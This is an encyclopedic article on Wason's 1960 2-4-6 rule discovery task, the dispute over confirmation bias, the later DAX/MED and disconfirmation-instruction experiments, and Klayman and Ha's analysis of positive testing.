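# Wason's 2-4-6 rule discovery task and its later variants

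## Wason's experiment of 1960 and the first dispute about it

The 2-4-6 task is a laboratory experiment on how people test their own guesses. The experimenter has in mind a rule about triples (sets of three numbers) and gives one example that fits it, the seed triple 2-4-6. The participant proposes other triples, is told whether each one fits, and announces the rule once confident of knowing it. Peter Wason (1924–2003), a British psychologist at University College London, devised the task, and psychologists have used and altered it for more than sixty years. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, described its first use, with 29 students. Only six were right at their first announcement. Most of the others had proposed only triples that fitted their existing guesses, a habit that psychologists later named "confirmation bias".

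### Popper, Bruner and the red circles

Wason's question came from the philosophy of science. He wanted to know whether intelligent people, when nobody has told them that they are doing science, proceed in anything like the way Karl Popper said scientists should. Popper had argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that science advances by refuting theories. Observations that agree with a theory are easy to collect but cannot prove it, since the next one may disagree, whereas one observation that contradicts a general law shows that the law is false. A result that shows a guess to be wrong is called a falsification. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt note in *When Falsification Fails* that Popper did give weight to agreeing results, but only when they came from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

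Wason looked for a method in *A Study of Thinking* (1956), in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin reported experiments on how people learn concepts. In one experiment, participants saw 81 designs, one for every combination of shape (cross, square or circle), colour (green, red or black), number of figures and number of borders. They picked designs one at a time to learn which belonged to a concept the experimenter had in mind. Some people guessed the concept, picked designs that fitted the guess, and kept it as long as the experimenter answered "yes". In *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, an obituary of their former teacher, Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003) recall that Bruner and his colleagues had also remarked that participants often made confirming checks they did not need.

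Wason saw that this way of working could leave a wrong guess undetected. Suppose the concept is "red figures", which covers 27 of the 81 designs, and the participant guesses "red circles", which covers nine. Every red circle is a red figure, so the participant can test all nine, get a "yes" each time, and not discover the mistake. Being a red circle is sufficient for belonging to the concept but not necessary, because red squares belong too. The right answer has to be both. A guess that is too narrow but falls entirely within the hidden rule, like "red circles", is called a sufficient rule. In Wason's medical parallel, a researcher who induces a deficit of some substance in the blood, and sees a certain symptom every time, has learned that the deficit is enough to cause the symptom. Further cases of the same kind cannot show whether the symptom also occurs without the deficit.

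Wason doubted that people would often fall into the trap in Bruner's experiment, because the red squares and red crosses were in full view and could remind participants of the other possibilities, and because the supply of red circles soon ran out. He wanted a task without either of these aids.

### The procedure

Wason tested psychology undergraduates, 17 men and 12 women, one at a time. He told them that he would give them three numbers that followed a simple rule, and that the rule concerned a relation between any three numbers and not their absolute size. They were to discover the rule by writing down triples of their own, with a reason for choosing each. They had no time limit, but they were to try to use as few triples as possible, and to write down the rule only when they felt "highly confident" of it.

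The participant then wrote a triple and a reason for it on a record sheet, under the numbers 2, 4, 6. Wason said whether the numbers conformed to the rule, and the participant noted the answer before writing the next triple. The sheet stayed on the table, so participants didn't have to remember earlier results. If a participant announced the wrong rule, Wason said so and asked them to carry on. A session ended when the participant announced the correct rule, wished to give up, or reached 45 minutes, regardless of what Wason had said about time.

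The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Wason chose such a broad rule because 2-4-6 suggests much narrower ones, such as even numbers, consecutive even numbers, numbers that go up by two, numbers that go up in equal steps, and a number followed by its double and triple. Any three consecutive even numbers in ascending order go up by two, any numbers that go up by two go up in equal steps, and any numbers that go up in equal steps are in increasing order. Any triple that fits one of these common guesses therefore also fits the hidden rule, so a participant who proposes only triples that fit their guess can continue indefinitely without hearing a "no". Wason designed the experiment so that relying on confirming evidence alone would "almost certainly lead to erroneous conclusions".

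Suppose a participant believes that the rule is "increasing by two". The triple 8-10-12 fits the guess and gets a "yes", as the participant expects. The triple 6-4-2 fits neither the guess nor the hidden rule, so it gets a "no", which the participant also expects. Neither answer shows that the guess is wrong. The triple 2-4-7, an example that Garavan and colleagues use, does show this, because it does not increase by two but still gets a "yes".

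Let G be the set of triples that fit the guess and R the set that fit the hidden rule. A triple can show that the guess is wrong only if it belongs to exactly one of these sets. When the guess is a sufficient rule, G lies entirely inside R, so the only triples that can show it is wrong are those that break the guess but still get a "yes". A "no" can never eliminate a sufficient rule, though it can show a participant that a rule such as "any three even numbers" is too broad.

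### What the students did

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never announced anything. Of the thirteen, ten were right on their next announcement and the other three made no more announcements. The most common first error by far was "increasing intervals of two". Some others were eccentric, such as "numbers which add up to twelve".

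Wason printed six of the record sheets, which are more instructive than the totals. Participant 1, a woman of 25 in her third year, began conventionally with 12-24-36 and 8-10-12. Her reason for the second was that the numbers were even and increased in twos. She then tried 2-6-10, even numbers increasing in fours, and the "yes" ruled out "increasing by two". A "no" to 6-4-2 suggested that direction mattered. Next she tried unequal steps with 2-6-8 and 8-54-98, and got a "yes" to both. Every number so far had been even. Her next triple was 1-17-23, for which she wrote only "ascending numbers", and after two more of the same kind she announced that as the rule, having used nine triples and nine minutes.

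Participant 4, a 19-year-old first-year student, proposed 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that one starts with any number and adds two each time. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the arithmetic mean of the other two. That was wrong too. She tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, and announced that the difference between neighbouring numbers is the same. After a third rejection she tried 12-8-4, was told that it did not fit the rule, and announced that one adds a number, always the same one, to form the next. Her second, third and fourth announcements are nearly the same rule in different words. (Wason noted small differences: 9-7-5 satisfies the second but not the fourth, and 5-7-5 arguably satisfies the third alone.) All five triples she proposed between her first and fourth announcements have equal steps. After the fourth,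 she tried 1-4-9, which has unequal steps, and found the rule at once, after 17 minutes.

Three students restated the same rule in different words in successive announcements, and three reworded a rejected rule immediately, without proposing another triple. In more than half of cases, the first triple proposed after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule. Wason thought that these students could not change the idea, so they changed its description and believed they had produced a new one. It reminded him of magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

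Wason compared the successful students with the rest using his eliminative/enumerative index. ("Enumerative" is the old term for induction that only accumulates agreeing cases.) He checked each reason a participant had written down against the triple it was written for and every later triple, then divided the total number of incompatible pairings by the total number of compatible ones. For example, Participant 4's first four triples and the reasons for them give ten pairings, of which eight are compatible. The other two pair her two reasons about even numbers with 1-3-5, so her index up to the first announcement is 2/8, or 0.25.

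The mean was 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong, and 15 of the 22 proposed no triple that clashed with any of their reasons. The successful students also heard "no" more often, for 21 per cent of their triples on average against 4 per cent, and proposed more triples before announcing a rule, with a mean of 8.0 against 3.68. For 18 of the 22 unsuccessful students, the reason for the very first triple reappeared as at least part of the first rule they announced.

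The gap in the index is large, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how many triples a person proposes. Someone who stops after four has ten pairings, four of which match a reason with its own triple and so will normally agree, which makes 1.5 the highest possible score. With eight triples the maximum is 3.5. Part of the difference between 1.79 and 0.24 therefore reflects the greater number of triples that successful students proposed, although the limit does not explain fifteen scores of zero. Second, the index does not distinguish trying to refute an old idea from looking for a case of a new one. When participant 1 moved from "increasing in twos" to "increasing in fours", her new triple conflicted with her old reason and raised her score, but she may have been doing either, and her score would be the same.

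### Could the students have had good reasons?

Wason considered other explanations for the thirteen who announced one wrong rule. He thought it unlikely that they had done so just to end the session, because they all seemed keen and showed considerable surprise when told they were wrong. They may have taken the task for a number-series puzzle like those in intelligence tests, which are supposed to have a single right continuation, and never suspected that several rules could fit. They might also have thought "increasing numbers" too trivial to be what a psychologist had in mind. Participant 5 offers some support for the puzzle explanation. After three triples she wrote that "these numbers can hardly have any other connection, unless it is very remote", and announced a progression of twos.

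Wason replied that missing the rule mattered less than using a strategy that made it hard to find. He allowed that for these thirteen, a run of "yes" answers might have kept them from thinking of any alternative until the first rejection. He thought this excuse no longer applied to the nine who went wrong twice or more, because they now knew that just announcing a rule would not end the session and that more than one rule could fit. Either they did not know how to test a rule themselves, or they preferred to announce it and let the experimenter judge it. Wason found the second explanation hard to believe because a guess is so easy to eliminate in this task. A subject can do it without a rival theory, by trying a triple that resembles the earlier successes but violates the current guess.

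Wason may have dismissed it too quickly. A wrong announcement carried no penalty and brought a definite answer, and the instructions had asked for as few triples as possible, so announcing early was a low-risk way to get information. Wason would presumably have replied, as he did in his discussion, that in real life no authority can tell us whether our inferences are correct. His broader conclusion, that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs outside an obviously scientific setting, also fits poorly with how the sessions ended. Six students found the rule at the first attempt and ten more at the second, and participants 4 and 6, whose record sheets he printed among the failures, both found it later, so at least 18 of the 29 succeeded.

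The first published attack came two years later in the same journal, from N. E. Wetherick. According to Evans and Johnson-Laird, he complained that the task tricked and misled the people who took it. His more lasting objection concerned the classification of tests, and Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, gives a full account of it. Wason had treated a triple that fits the participant's idea as an attempt to confirm it, and a triple that does not fit as an attempt to eliminate it. Wetherick replied that one cannot tell what a person is attempting without knowing which answer the person expects. Proposing a triple that fits the current guess is what psychologists now call a positive test, and proposing one that does not fit is a negative test. Either kind can serve either purpose. Cowley, in *Hypothesis Testing*, her doctoral thesis, lists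 the four combinations, here for someone whose guess is "even numbers ascending in twos":

| Triple | Kind of test | Answer the participant expects | What the participant is attempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | positive | "yes" | to confirm the guess |
| 24-26-28 | positive | "no" | to falsify the guess |
| 5-10-15 | negative | "yes" | to falsify the guess |
| 23-25-27 | negative | "no" | to confirm the guess |

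The last row is the most serious problem for Wason's index. A student who proposes 23-25-27 and firmly expects a "no" is looking for reassurance, yet the index would count the triple as eliminative. In the second row, the opposite happens. The student suspects that the guess is wrong but proposes a triple that the index counts as merely confirming it. Wason asked his students for reasons but not for predictions, so his records do not show which rows they belonged in.

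Participants' reasons sometimes hint at the answer they hoped for. Participant 6, a second-year student of 23, tried 3-5-1 early on, with the note that the numbers need not be in ascending or descending order, and then 5-3-1, because the rule "could be in descending order". Both notes read as though he hoped for a "yes". Both triples got a "no", and he announced ascending numbers separated by two. By then he had varied the order, the starting point and whether the numbers were even or odd, but never the size of the step, which was the only thing wrong with his guess. He took 38 minutes and some rewording to reach the rule, but his early tests are hard to describe as a refusal to look for contrary evidence.

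Wason answered Wetherick in print in 1962 and returned to the subject in 1968, still feeling misunderstood. Evans and Johnson-Laird quote his defence: he had never been interested in whether people found the rule, only in "how they behaved when their hypotheses had been corroborated by confirming evidence". By then he had a further experiment to point to. He had asked students who announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong, and most of them said that they would go on proposing triples that fitted it. (Those who had gone wrong, he added, were amused at their own stupidity and found the experience instructive, while those who had been right from the start treated him with "bland condescension" and could not see the point of the experiment.)

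This is better evidence than the index, because the students described their policy in their own words and Wason did not have to infer it from their triples. But it only partly answers Wetherick's objection. Someone who plans to keep proposing triples that fit their guess may expect a "yes" every time, or may be waiting for a "no" that would reveal an error. Waiting for a "no" works against many wrong guesses but fails when the guess is too narrow, and Wason had picked his rule so that nearly every natural guess would be too narrow.

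## The name "confirmation bias" and the experiments of Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney

### Where the name came from

The phrase "confirmation bias" does not occur in Wason's 1960 paper, although popular accounts often credit him with coining it that year. Even specialists disagree about what he called the habit. Gale and Ball gave his label as "confirmation bias" in *Does Positivity Bias Explain Patterns of Performance on Wason's 2-4-6 Task?* (2002). In *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (2005), they gave it as "verification bias" and described "confirmation bias" as the more usual current name.

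The second version is closer to what Wason had in print by 1972. *Psychology of Reasoning*, which he published that year with Philip Johnson-Laird, uses the phrase "bias towards verification". In *"Confirmation bias" and "written out of"*, an exchange on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Stephen Goranson (2020) reports that he found the concept in the book but not the phrase "confirmation bias". He looked because the Oxford English Dictionary had recently added the phrase, with 1977 as its earliest date.

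That date is probably too late. Another member of the list, Garson O'Toole, found the phrase in a 1976 doctoral thesis by James Levin, who used it for the tendency of his model of thinking to look for information about whichever ideas were already active. O'Toole had seen only snippets of the thesis in Google Books and wanted someone to check a printed copy. An online catalogue of research papers has an even earlier entry, *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1975), by the psychologists Clifford Mynatt and Michael Doherty, who published an article under the same title with Ryan Tweney in 1977. A catalogue date is weaker evidence than a printed page, but if this one is right, they used the phrase two years before the dictionary's first example.

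This evidence doesn't settle who first used the phrase. Neither Goranson nor O'Toole mentions checking Wason's 1962 reply to Wetherick or his 1968 papers, so Wason may have used it there. The idea predates 1960. O'Toole also found a 1959 book on child development in which the researchers worried that their raters had responded to the data "with a bias toward confirmation".

Readers may have assumed that Wason coined the name because writers in 1977 credited him with discovering the bias. Mynatt and Doherty, now writing with Tweney, began the 1977 article by saying that Wason and Johnson-Laird's work suggested "the existence of a confirmation bias, at least on abstract problems". In a thesis of the same year on the game Mastermind, Virginia Walker Lawrence wrote that Wason and Johnson-Laird had "observed" the confirmation bias.

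The name has also had more than one meaning from the start. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, used the variant "confirmatory bias" for a tendency to give weight to experiences that agree with one's opinions and to overlook or dismiss the rest. That concerns how people treat evidence they already have, whereas Wason's students had gone wrong in choosing what evidence to collect. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, complained that researchers used the term for both of these, and also for paying too much attention to the occasions when two events occur together. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney's 1977 experiment showed that a person can have one of these failings without the others.

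### A world of triangles and discs

Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney wanted to know whether the bias would also appear in a task more like research than an abstract puzzle. Gorman (1981) describes the experiment in detail in his doctoral thesis, *How Communication and Confirmatory Strategies Affect the Search for Truth*. They sat 45 introductory psychology students, one at a time, at a computer terminal whose screen showed triangles, squares and discs, some fully lit and others half lit. Each student could send a "particle", a small dot of light, across the screen and watch how it moved, and had to work out what governed its motion.

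A particle stopped only when it came within four centimetres of the centre of a half-lit figure, whatever the figure's shape. But the experimenters had arranged the first two screens to suggest that triangles played some part in stopping particles. Every triangle on them was either half lit or within the stopping distance of a figure that was. Twenty students began with a guess about triangles, twelve with one about brightness and thirteen with other ideas.

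The students then looked at pairs of photographs of further screens and chose which screen in each pair to use to test their guesses. Some screens were likely to produce results that agreed with a triangle guess, while others made it easy to refute. For instance, the particle passes a fully lit triangle that is far from any half-lit figure, which a student with a triangle guess would not expect. Of the twenty students with a triangle guess, fifteen chose a confirming screen first, and over 70 per cent of the group's choices were confirming screens, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The preference is clear, though weaker than among Wason's unsuccessful students.

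Next the students fired particles, either at the screens they had chosen or at others. Eleven of the twenty got a result that contradicted the triangle guess, and ten of those eleven went on to find the law. Only four of the other nine found it. These groups are small, and the experimenters did not decide who would get a contradictory result, so the eleven may have been more careful workers. Still, nearly all of them gave up a wrong idea after a result contradicted it. They were biased in choosing tests, but they hardly showed the bias Mahoney described, the discrediting of unwelcome results.

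It did appear in another experiment of the period, which Gorman also describes. Mahoney and DeMonbreun gave the 2-4-6 task to fifteen psychologists, fifteen physical scientists and fifteen Protestant ministers. The scientists returned to guesses that the answers had already ruled out more often than the ministers did, and the only two people who made no wrong announcement were ministers. Gorman thought two studies with such different tasks were not enough to conclude that students handle contrary evidence better than scientists. The tasks may explain much of the contrast. The screens varied in little besides shape and brightness, so a student who abandoned triangles had few alternatives to consider, whereas someone who gave up "increasing by two" had many arithmetical relations to choose from.

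The computer's results were also always correct, as laboratory results are not, so a single contrary result was a good reason to drop a guess. Gorman gives the example of the physicist Walter Kaufmann, whose measurements contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity soon after its publication. Nobody at the time could find fault with the experiment, but Einstein kept his theory. About ten years later, Kaufmann's equipment was found to have been inadequate for the test.

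In 1978 Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney published a second study, which used a much more complicated simulated world. None of the participants fully worked out its laws. Klayman and Ha list both studies among those in which people looked mostly at cases they expected to fit their guesses.

The 1977 experiment also bore directly on Popper's advice to scientists. Some students were told to confirm their guesses, some to disconfirm them, and the rest merely to test them. The first two groups also read an example from the history of science. The instructions made no difference to who found the law. Students who thought of brightness at once did well, and the others did considerably worse. Gorman supposed that the students had ignored the instructions. If so, the experiment shows that the advice is hard to get across, but not whether it would work for someone who followed it.

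### Three remedies that failed

Tweney, Doherty, Mynatt and four colleagues took up that question in 1980 with four experiments on Wason's own task. In the first, they told participants to try to disconfirm their guesses. This time participants readily changed the way they tested, but they were no more efficient at finding the rule.

This result was more awkward than the one from 1977 because it seemed to show that people were not missing the rule for want of trying to refute their guesses. If they were, those who did try should have found it more often. One possible reason they did not is that a triple can fail to fit a guess without refuting it. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, compare 6-4-2 with 1-7-23 as tests of "even numbers going up by two". Neither triple fits the guess, but only 1-7-23 gets the "yes" that refutes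 it, and the instruction to disconfirm does not help participants choose between them. To see in advance that 1-7-23 is the better test, a participant would have to suspect that the steps need not be equal, which is most of the solution.

In the second experiment, on timing, Tweney and his colleagues let participants build up a strongly held guess from agreeing results before introducing the possibility of disconfirming it. The delay made no difference to efficiency either. It was a reasonable idea to test, because people who try to disprove every guess from the start may never develop one worth testing, and a firm guess gives them a definite target.

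The third experiment was based on "strong inference", a method John Platt had advocated in 1964, in which scientists set up several rival hypotheses and look for an experiment that would exclude some of them. Participants who were trained to work with more than one hypothesis at each step did worse than those without the training.

Keeping several guesses in mind is harder than keeping one, and that may be the only difficulty, but the structure of the task suggests another. Suppose a participant has two guesses, "even numbers in increasing order" and "numbers going up by two". The triple 1-3-5 distinguishes them well because it fits only the second. The answer is "yes", which rules out the first guess, but the second is also wrong because the rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Strong inference works when the correct hypothesis is among the candidates, and the seed triple 2-4-6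 tends to suggest candidates that are all too narrow.

### DAX and MED

In the fourth experiment, Tweney and his colleagues reframed Wason's task without changing its logic. They asked participants to discover two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, and gave 2-4-6 as an example of DAX. After each new triple, the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of Wason's "yes" or "no". Triples that fit Wason's original rule, numbers in increasing order, were DAX, and all others were MED.

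Success rose sharply. Gale and Ball report that in later studies with this dual-goal version, over 60 per cent of participants commonly find the rule, compared with about 20 per cent at the first announcement in the standard task. Researchers usually score only the DAX rule, so a participant's account of MED does not affect the score.

An invented session shows how the new wording can help. The participant starts by supposing that DAX means numbers going up in equal steps.

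| Triple | What the participant is thinking | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Equal steps, so this should be DAX | DAX |
| 5-10-15 | Equal steps again, with a different size of step | DAX |
| 1-2-10 | DAX seems clear; perhaps MED means unequal steps | DAX |
| 10-2-1 | Steps don't matter, then; perhaps MED means going down | MED |
| 3-9-4 | This goes up and then down | MED |
| 5-5-5 | This does neither | MED |

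The participant announces that DAX triples increase and that MED triples are all the others.

In Wason's version, a participant who was satisfied with "equal steps" after 5-10-15 would have had no obvious reason to go on, and could have announced the rule there. Here there is a second rule to find, so the participant makes a guess about MED and tests it with a third triple that fits it, 1-2-10. This triple breaks the DAX guess but fits the DAX rule, so the participant unintentionally refutes the DAX guess by showing that equal steps are sufficient but not necessary.

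Klayman and Ha point out that people in the DAX/MED version made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and tested each with triples that fitted it. Together with the first experiment, this weakens Wason's diagnosis. Participants who deliberately tried to refute their guesses gained nothing by it, while those who kept testing in the way Wason had criticised, but for two rules at once, did far better.

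The last three triples in the table illustrate the explanation that Tweney and his colleagues tentatively offered. In the standard task, "no" tells the participant that a triple does not belong, and since there is no other category for it, the triple looks like a mistake to put aside. "MED" carries the same information but makes the triple an example of something the participant is trying to describe. Once 10-2-1, 3-9-4 and 5-5-5 are all MED, it is natural to ask what they have in common, and the answer (none of them rises at every step) also gives the DAX rule. Although a "no" cannot eliminate a guess that is too narrow, several of them together show where the hidden rule stops.

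Tweney and his colleagues considered the question unresolved. They wrote that the key lay in how evidence relates to participants' "entire conceptualization of the problem at hand". This is more a direction for research than an explanation, and from the 1990s on, other psychologists proposed several competing accounts.

### When telling people to disconfirm did help

Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, soon challenged the first experiment's negative result. They again told some participants to disconfirm their guesses, told others to confirm them, and gave a control group no strategy. The disconfirming group found the rule significantly more often than either other group. Its members also sought and got significantly more results that showed their guesses were wrong.

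A sign of this had appeared in Gorman's doctoral research, in which groups of four played New Eleusis, a card game designed to model the search for truth. In his main experiment, groups told to disconfirm tried to do so but did no better than groups told to confirm. In a follow-up, the instructions to disconfirm did help, provided that players had as much freedom as possible to design their own experiments. Gorman argued that when the choice of experiments is limited, people trying to confirm a guess may find a refutation by luck, and so do as well as those looking for one.

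For the 2-4-6 task, Gorman and Gorman instead attribute the difference to their not telling participants whether their guesses at the rule were right until the experiment was over. In Wason's procedure, the experimenter tells participants when a rule they announce is wrong. Participants who can rely on this have less need to look for falsifications, so advice to look for them should make less difference. Without this feedback, participants can discover a mistake only by proposing a triple that exposes it, which is closer to the real-life situation that Wason cared about.

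The explanation is persuasive, but Gorman and Gorman did not test it directly. All three of their groups worked without verdicts, so the evidence that verdicts matter comes from comparing their experiment with earlier ones, which may have differed in other ways. Klayman and Ha suggest one possible difference when they cite this study as a sign that people test more widely if they have enough opportunities and no pressure to reach a quick judgement. The studies may also have measured slightly different things, since a strategy can eventually lead more people to the rule without making the search more efficient.

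The benefit also depended on the rule. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version*, kept the seed triple 2-4-6 but replaced "increasing numbers" with the broader rule "three different numbers". With this rule, the instruction to disconfirm did not significantly improve performance. Participants proposed more triples that conflicted with their guesses, but could not get the contrary evidence they needed. For example, a participant could try 6-4-2, then 1-7-23, then 50-3-8, overturning one narrow guess after another and hearing "yes" every time, until "any three numbers" looked like the answer. Only a triple with a repeated number, such as 4-4-7, would show that this is wrong, and the earlier answers give no reason to try one.

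Gorman, Stafford and Gorman also tried the DAX/MED wording with this rule. Vallee-Tourangeau and New, who cite this study among others, report that the wording doubles and sometimes triples the rate of discovery, and that participants propose more triples and a larger share of MED ones. Someone looking for two rules knows that MED triples must exist, so they still have a reason to keep looking after a long run of "DAX" answers.

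## Is testing what fits the guess a mistake?

Wason thought that students who proposed only triples fitting their guess were failing to look for errors. Klayman and Ha disputed this in 1987. They agreed that people mostly test triples that fit their guess, a habit they named the positive test strategy, but argued that it is often a good way to find out that a guess is wrong. They said it fails in the 2-4-6 task because the usual guesses are all narrower than the hidden rule.

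Klayman and Ha's argument starts from an ambiguity in the phrase "seeking disconfirmation", which can mean making negative tests or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. Popper recommended the second, but psychologists had mostly counted how often people did the first. Klayman and Ha thought this confusion had contributed to the dispute between Wason and Wetherick, and to a later one involving Mahoney, Tweney, Doherty and Mynatt. In Wason's task both meanings call for the same tests, but in other situations they can call for opposite ones.

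### Five relations between the guess and the rule

Let H be the set of triples that fit the guess (labelled G earlier) and T, for "target", the set of triples that fit the hidden rule (labelled R earlier). Klayman and Ha distinguish five ways H and T can be related. The table shows them for someone whose guess is "increasing by two".

| Relation | Example of a hidden rule | Can a positive test falsify the guess? | Can a negative test falsify it? |
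|---|---|---|---|
| H is narrower than T | increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| H and T overlap | three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| H is broader than T | consecutive even numbers, ascending | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| H and T are disjoint | decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |
| H and T are identical | increasing by two | No | No |

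The disjoint case cannot arise in Wason's task if the guess fits the seed triple, because 2-4-6 then fits both the guess and the rule. Any of the other cases can arise, and the participant has no way of knowing which one applies.

The same is true of ordinary problems. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to sell its products. If any visual advertising would work, the belief is too narrow. More television commercials will all succeed, so the manufacturer can discover the mistake only by trying something else, such as a magazine advertisement. If only prime-time commercials work, the belief is too broad. Magazine advertisements will fail as expected, and the manufacturer can discover the mistake only by running more television commercials, some of them outside prime time.

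The two kinds of test also reveal different errors, and one error may matter more than the other. A personnel director who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should use positive tests, checking the applicants judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to use negative tests, checking the people judged free of the disease.

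### Counting the cases

Suppose that both errors matter equally and one simply wants to know whether the guess is right. Klayman and Ha compare the two kinds of test using four quantities:

- p(t) is the proportion of all cases that belong to T.
- p(h) is the proportion of all cases that belong to H.
- z+ is the chance that a positive test falsifies the guess, which is the proportion of H that lies outside T.
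- z− is the chance that a negative test falsifies the guess, which is the proportion of cases outside H that belong to T.

The part of T that lies outside H makes up z− × (1 − p(h)) of all cases, so the part inside H makes up p(t) − z− × (1 − p(h)). Dividing this by p(h) gives the proportion of H that is correct, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the proportion that is wrong:

z+ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z− × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

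If the guess is about the right size, so that p(h) is roughly equal to p(t), this simplifies to:

z+ = z− × (1 − p(t))/p(t)

When T covers less than half of all cases, the fraction on the right is greater than 1, and a positive test is more likely to falsify the guess than a negative one. If H and T are the same size, there are as many cases in H but outside T as there are in T but outside H. The first group makes up a larger share of H than the second does of everything outside H, because H is the smaller set. Klayman and Ha give the example of AIDS, which was then very rare in the United States. Finding a patient outside the supposed risk group would be very hard. Healthy people inside the group are much easier to find, and they also show that the hypothesis is not exactly right.

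Triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10 make the comparison concrete. There are 1,000 of them if order matters and numbers may repeat.

| Guess (number of triples) | Hidden rule (number of triples) | z+ | z− |
|---|---|---|---|
| increasing by two (6) | increasing (120) | 0/6 = 0 | 114/994 ≈ 0.11 |
| increasing by two (6) | three even numbers (125) | 3/6 = 0.5 | 122/994 ≈ 0.12 |
| increasing (120) | increasing by two (6) | 114/120 = 0.95 | 0/880 = 0 |
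| increasing (120) | three even numbers (125) | 110/120 ≈ 0.92 | 115/880 ≈ 0.13 |

In the last row the guess and the rule are nearly the same size, and a positive test is about seven times as likely to expose the error. The first row is Wason's case. His rule covers a minority of triples (about a sixth, Klayman and Ha note, if the numbers come from a large range), so it meets that condition. It fails the equal-size condition because it is twenty times as large as the guess. When the guess is smaller than the rule, the sizes alone do not determine which test is better. The first two rows have almost the same sizes, but negative tests are better in one and positive tests in the other.

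In the first row, only a negative test can work, but one chosen at random succeeds about one time in nine. This is one reason why telling people to disconfirm their guesses helped so little in the experiments by Tweney and his colleagues.

It is harder to say how often the two conditions hold outside the laboratory. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate rare things and put little faith in a hypothesis that predicts far too many or too few cases. A psychiatrist who doesn't yet know what causes schizophrenia still knows roughly how common it is, and can reject a theory that implies half the population has it. But Wason's students did not know what share of triples fitted the rule, so they could not tell that "increasing by two" covered far too few of them.

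The task also left out half of the positive test strategy. In many investigations, one can start from known cases and check whether they have the features the hypothesis requires. Meteorologists who think that certain weather conditions are necessary for tornadoes can study places where tornadoes have occurred, which is much quicker than waiting for a tornado where those conditions are absent. If Wason had let a participant ask for another triple that fitted the rule, chosen at random from those in the table, 114 of the 120 possible answers would have refuted "increasing by two".

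Klayman and Ha extended the analysis to cases where results are sometimes wrong and even the best rule has exceptions. A single contrary result is then not conclusive, and an agreeing one counts as some evidence for the guess. But the choice of test hardly changes. One should prefer the test whose chance of contradicting the guess most exceeds the error rate of even the best rule.

They thought people use positive testing by default when a task is abstract or demanding, without working out whether it suits the task. It then misleads them when the conditions for it do not hold. A 1983 study by Trope and Bassok gave them a hint that people can be more selective. Participants chose questions to ask in order to judge someone's personality, and they preferred positive tests only when the trait was extreme, such as "extremely polite" rather than "on the polite side". Positive tests should work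 best for extreme traits, because these cover fewer kinds of behaviour.

### Rare properties and rules not yet thought of

Klayman and Ha mainly compared tests of a single guess by their chance of refuting it. Later researchers asked which test gives the most information when several hypotheses are possible. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, applied this idea to another of Wason's puzzles. Participants see four cards, showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel also has an even number. Only a vowel with an odd number breaks this rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. In the results Oaksford and Chater cite, 4 per cent of people chose that pair, while 46 per cent chose A and 2.

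Oaksford and Chater assumed that people want to reduce their uncertainty about whether the rule holds or the two sides of the cards are unrelated. They measured uncertainty in bits, as −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses give one bit. In their example, the claim is that eating tripe makes people sick. They suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, that one in ten feels sick anyway, and that the claim is as likely to be true as false. Asking a tripe eater how they feel then removes 0.76 bits of uncertainty on average. Asking a sick person whether they ate tripe removes 0.16, asking a well person removes 0.05, and asking someone who avoids tripe removes none. These questions correspond to turning over A, 2, 7 and K, which is also the order of how often people choose the cards.

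The order depends on tripe eating and sickness both being uncommon, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. They equated it with Klayman and Ha's assumption about minorities and offered some evidence that people reason as if it were true, but said that testing it properly would require a study of the environment. The card puzzle also differs from the 2-4-6 task in supplying the rule to be tested, so nobody can go wrong by thinking of one that is too narrow. For the 2-4-6 task, Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *Another look at eliminative and enumerative behaviour in a conceptual task*, preferred a different account from the positive test strategy, arguing that one must also explain how people generate their guesses.

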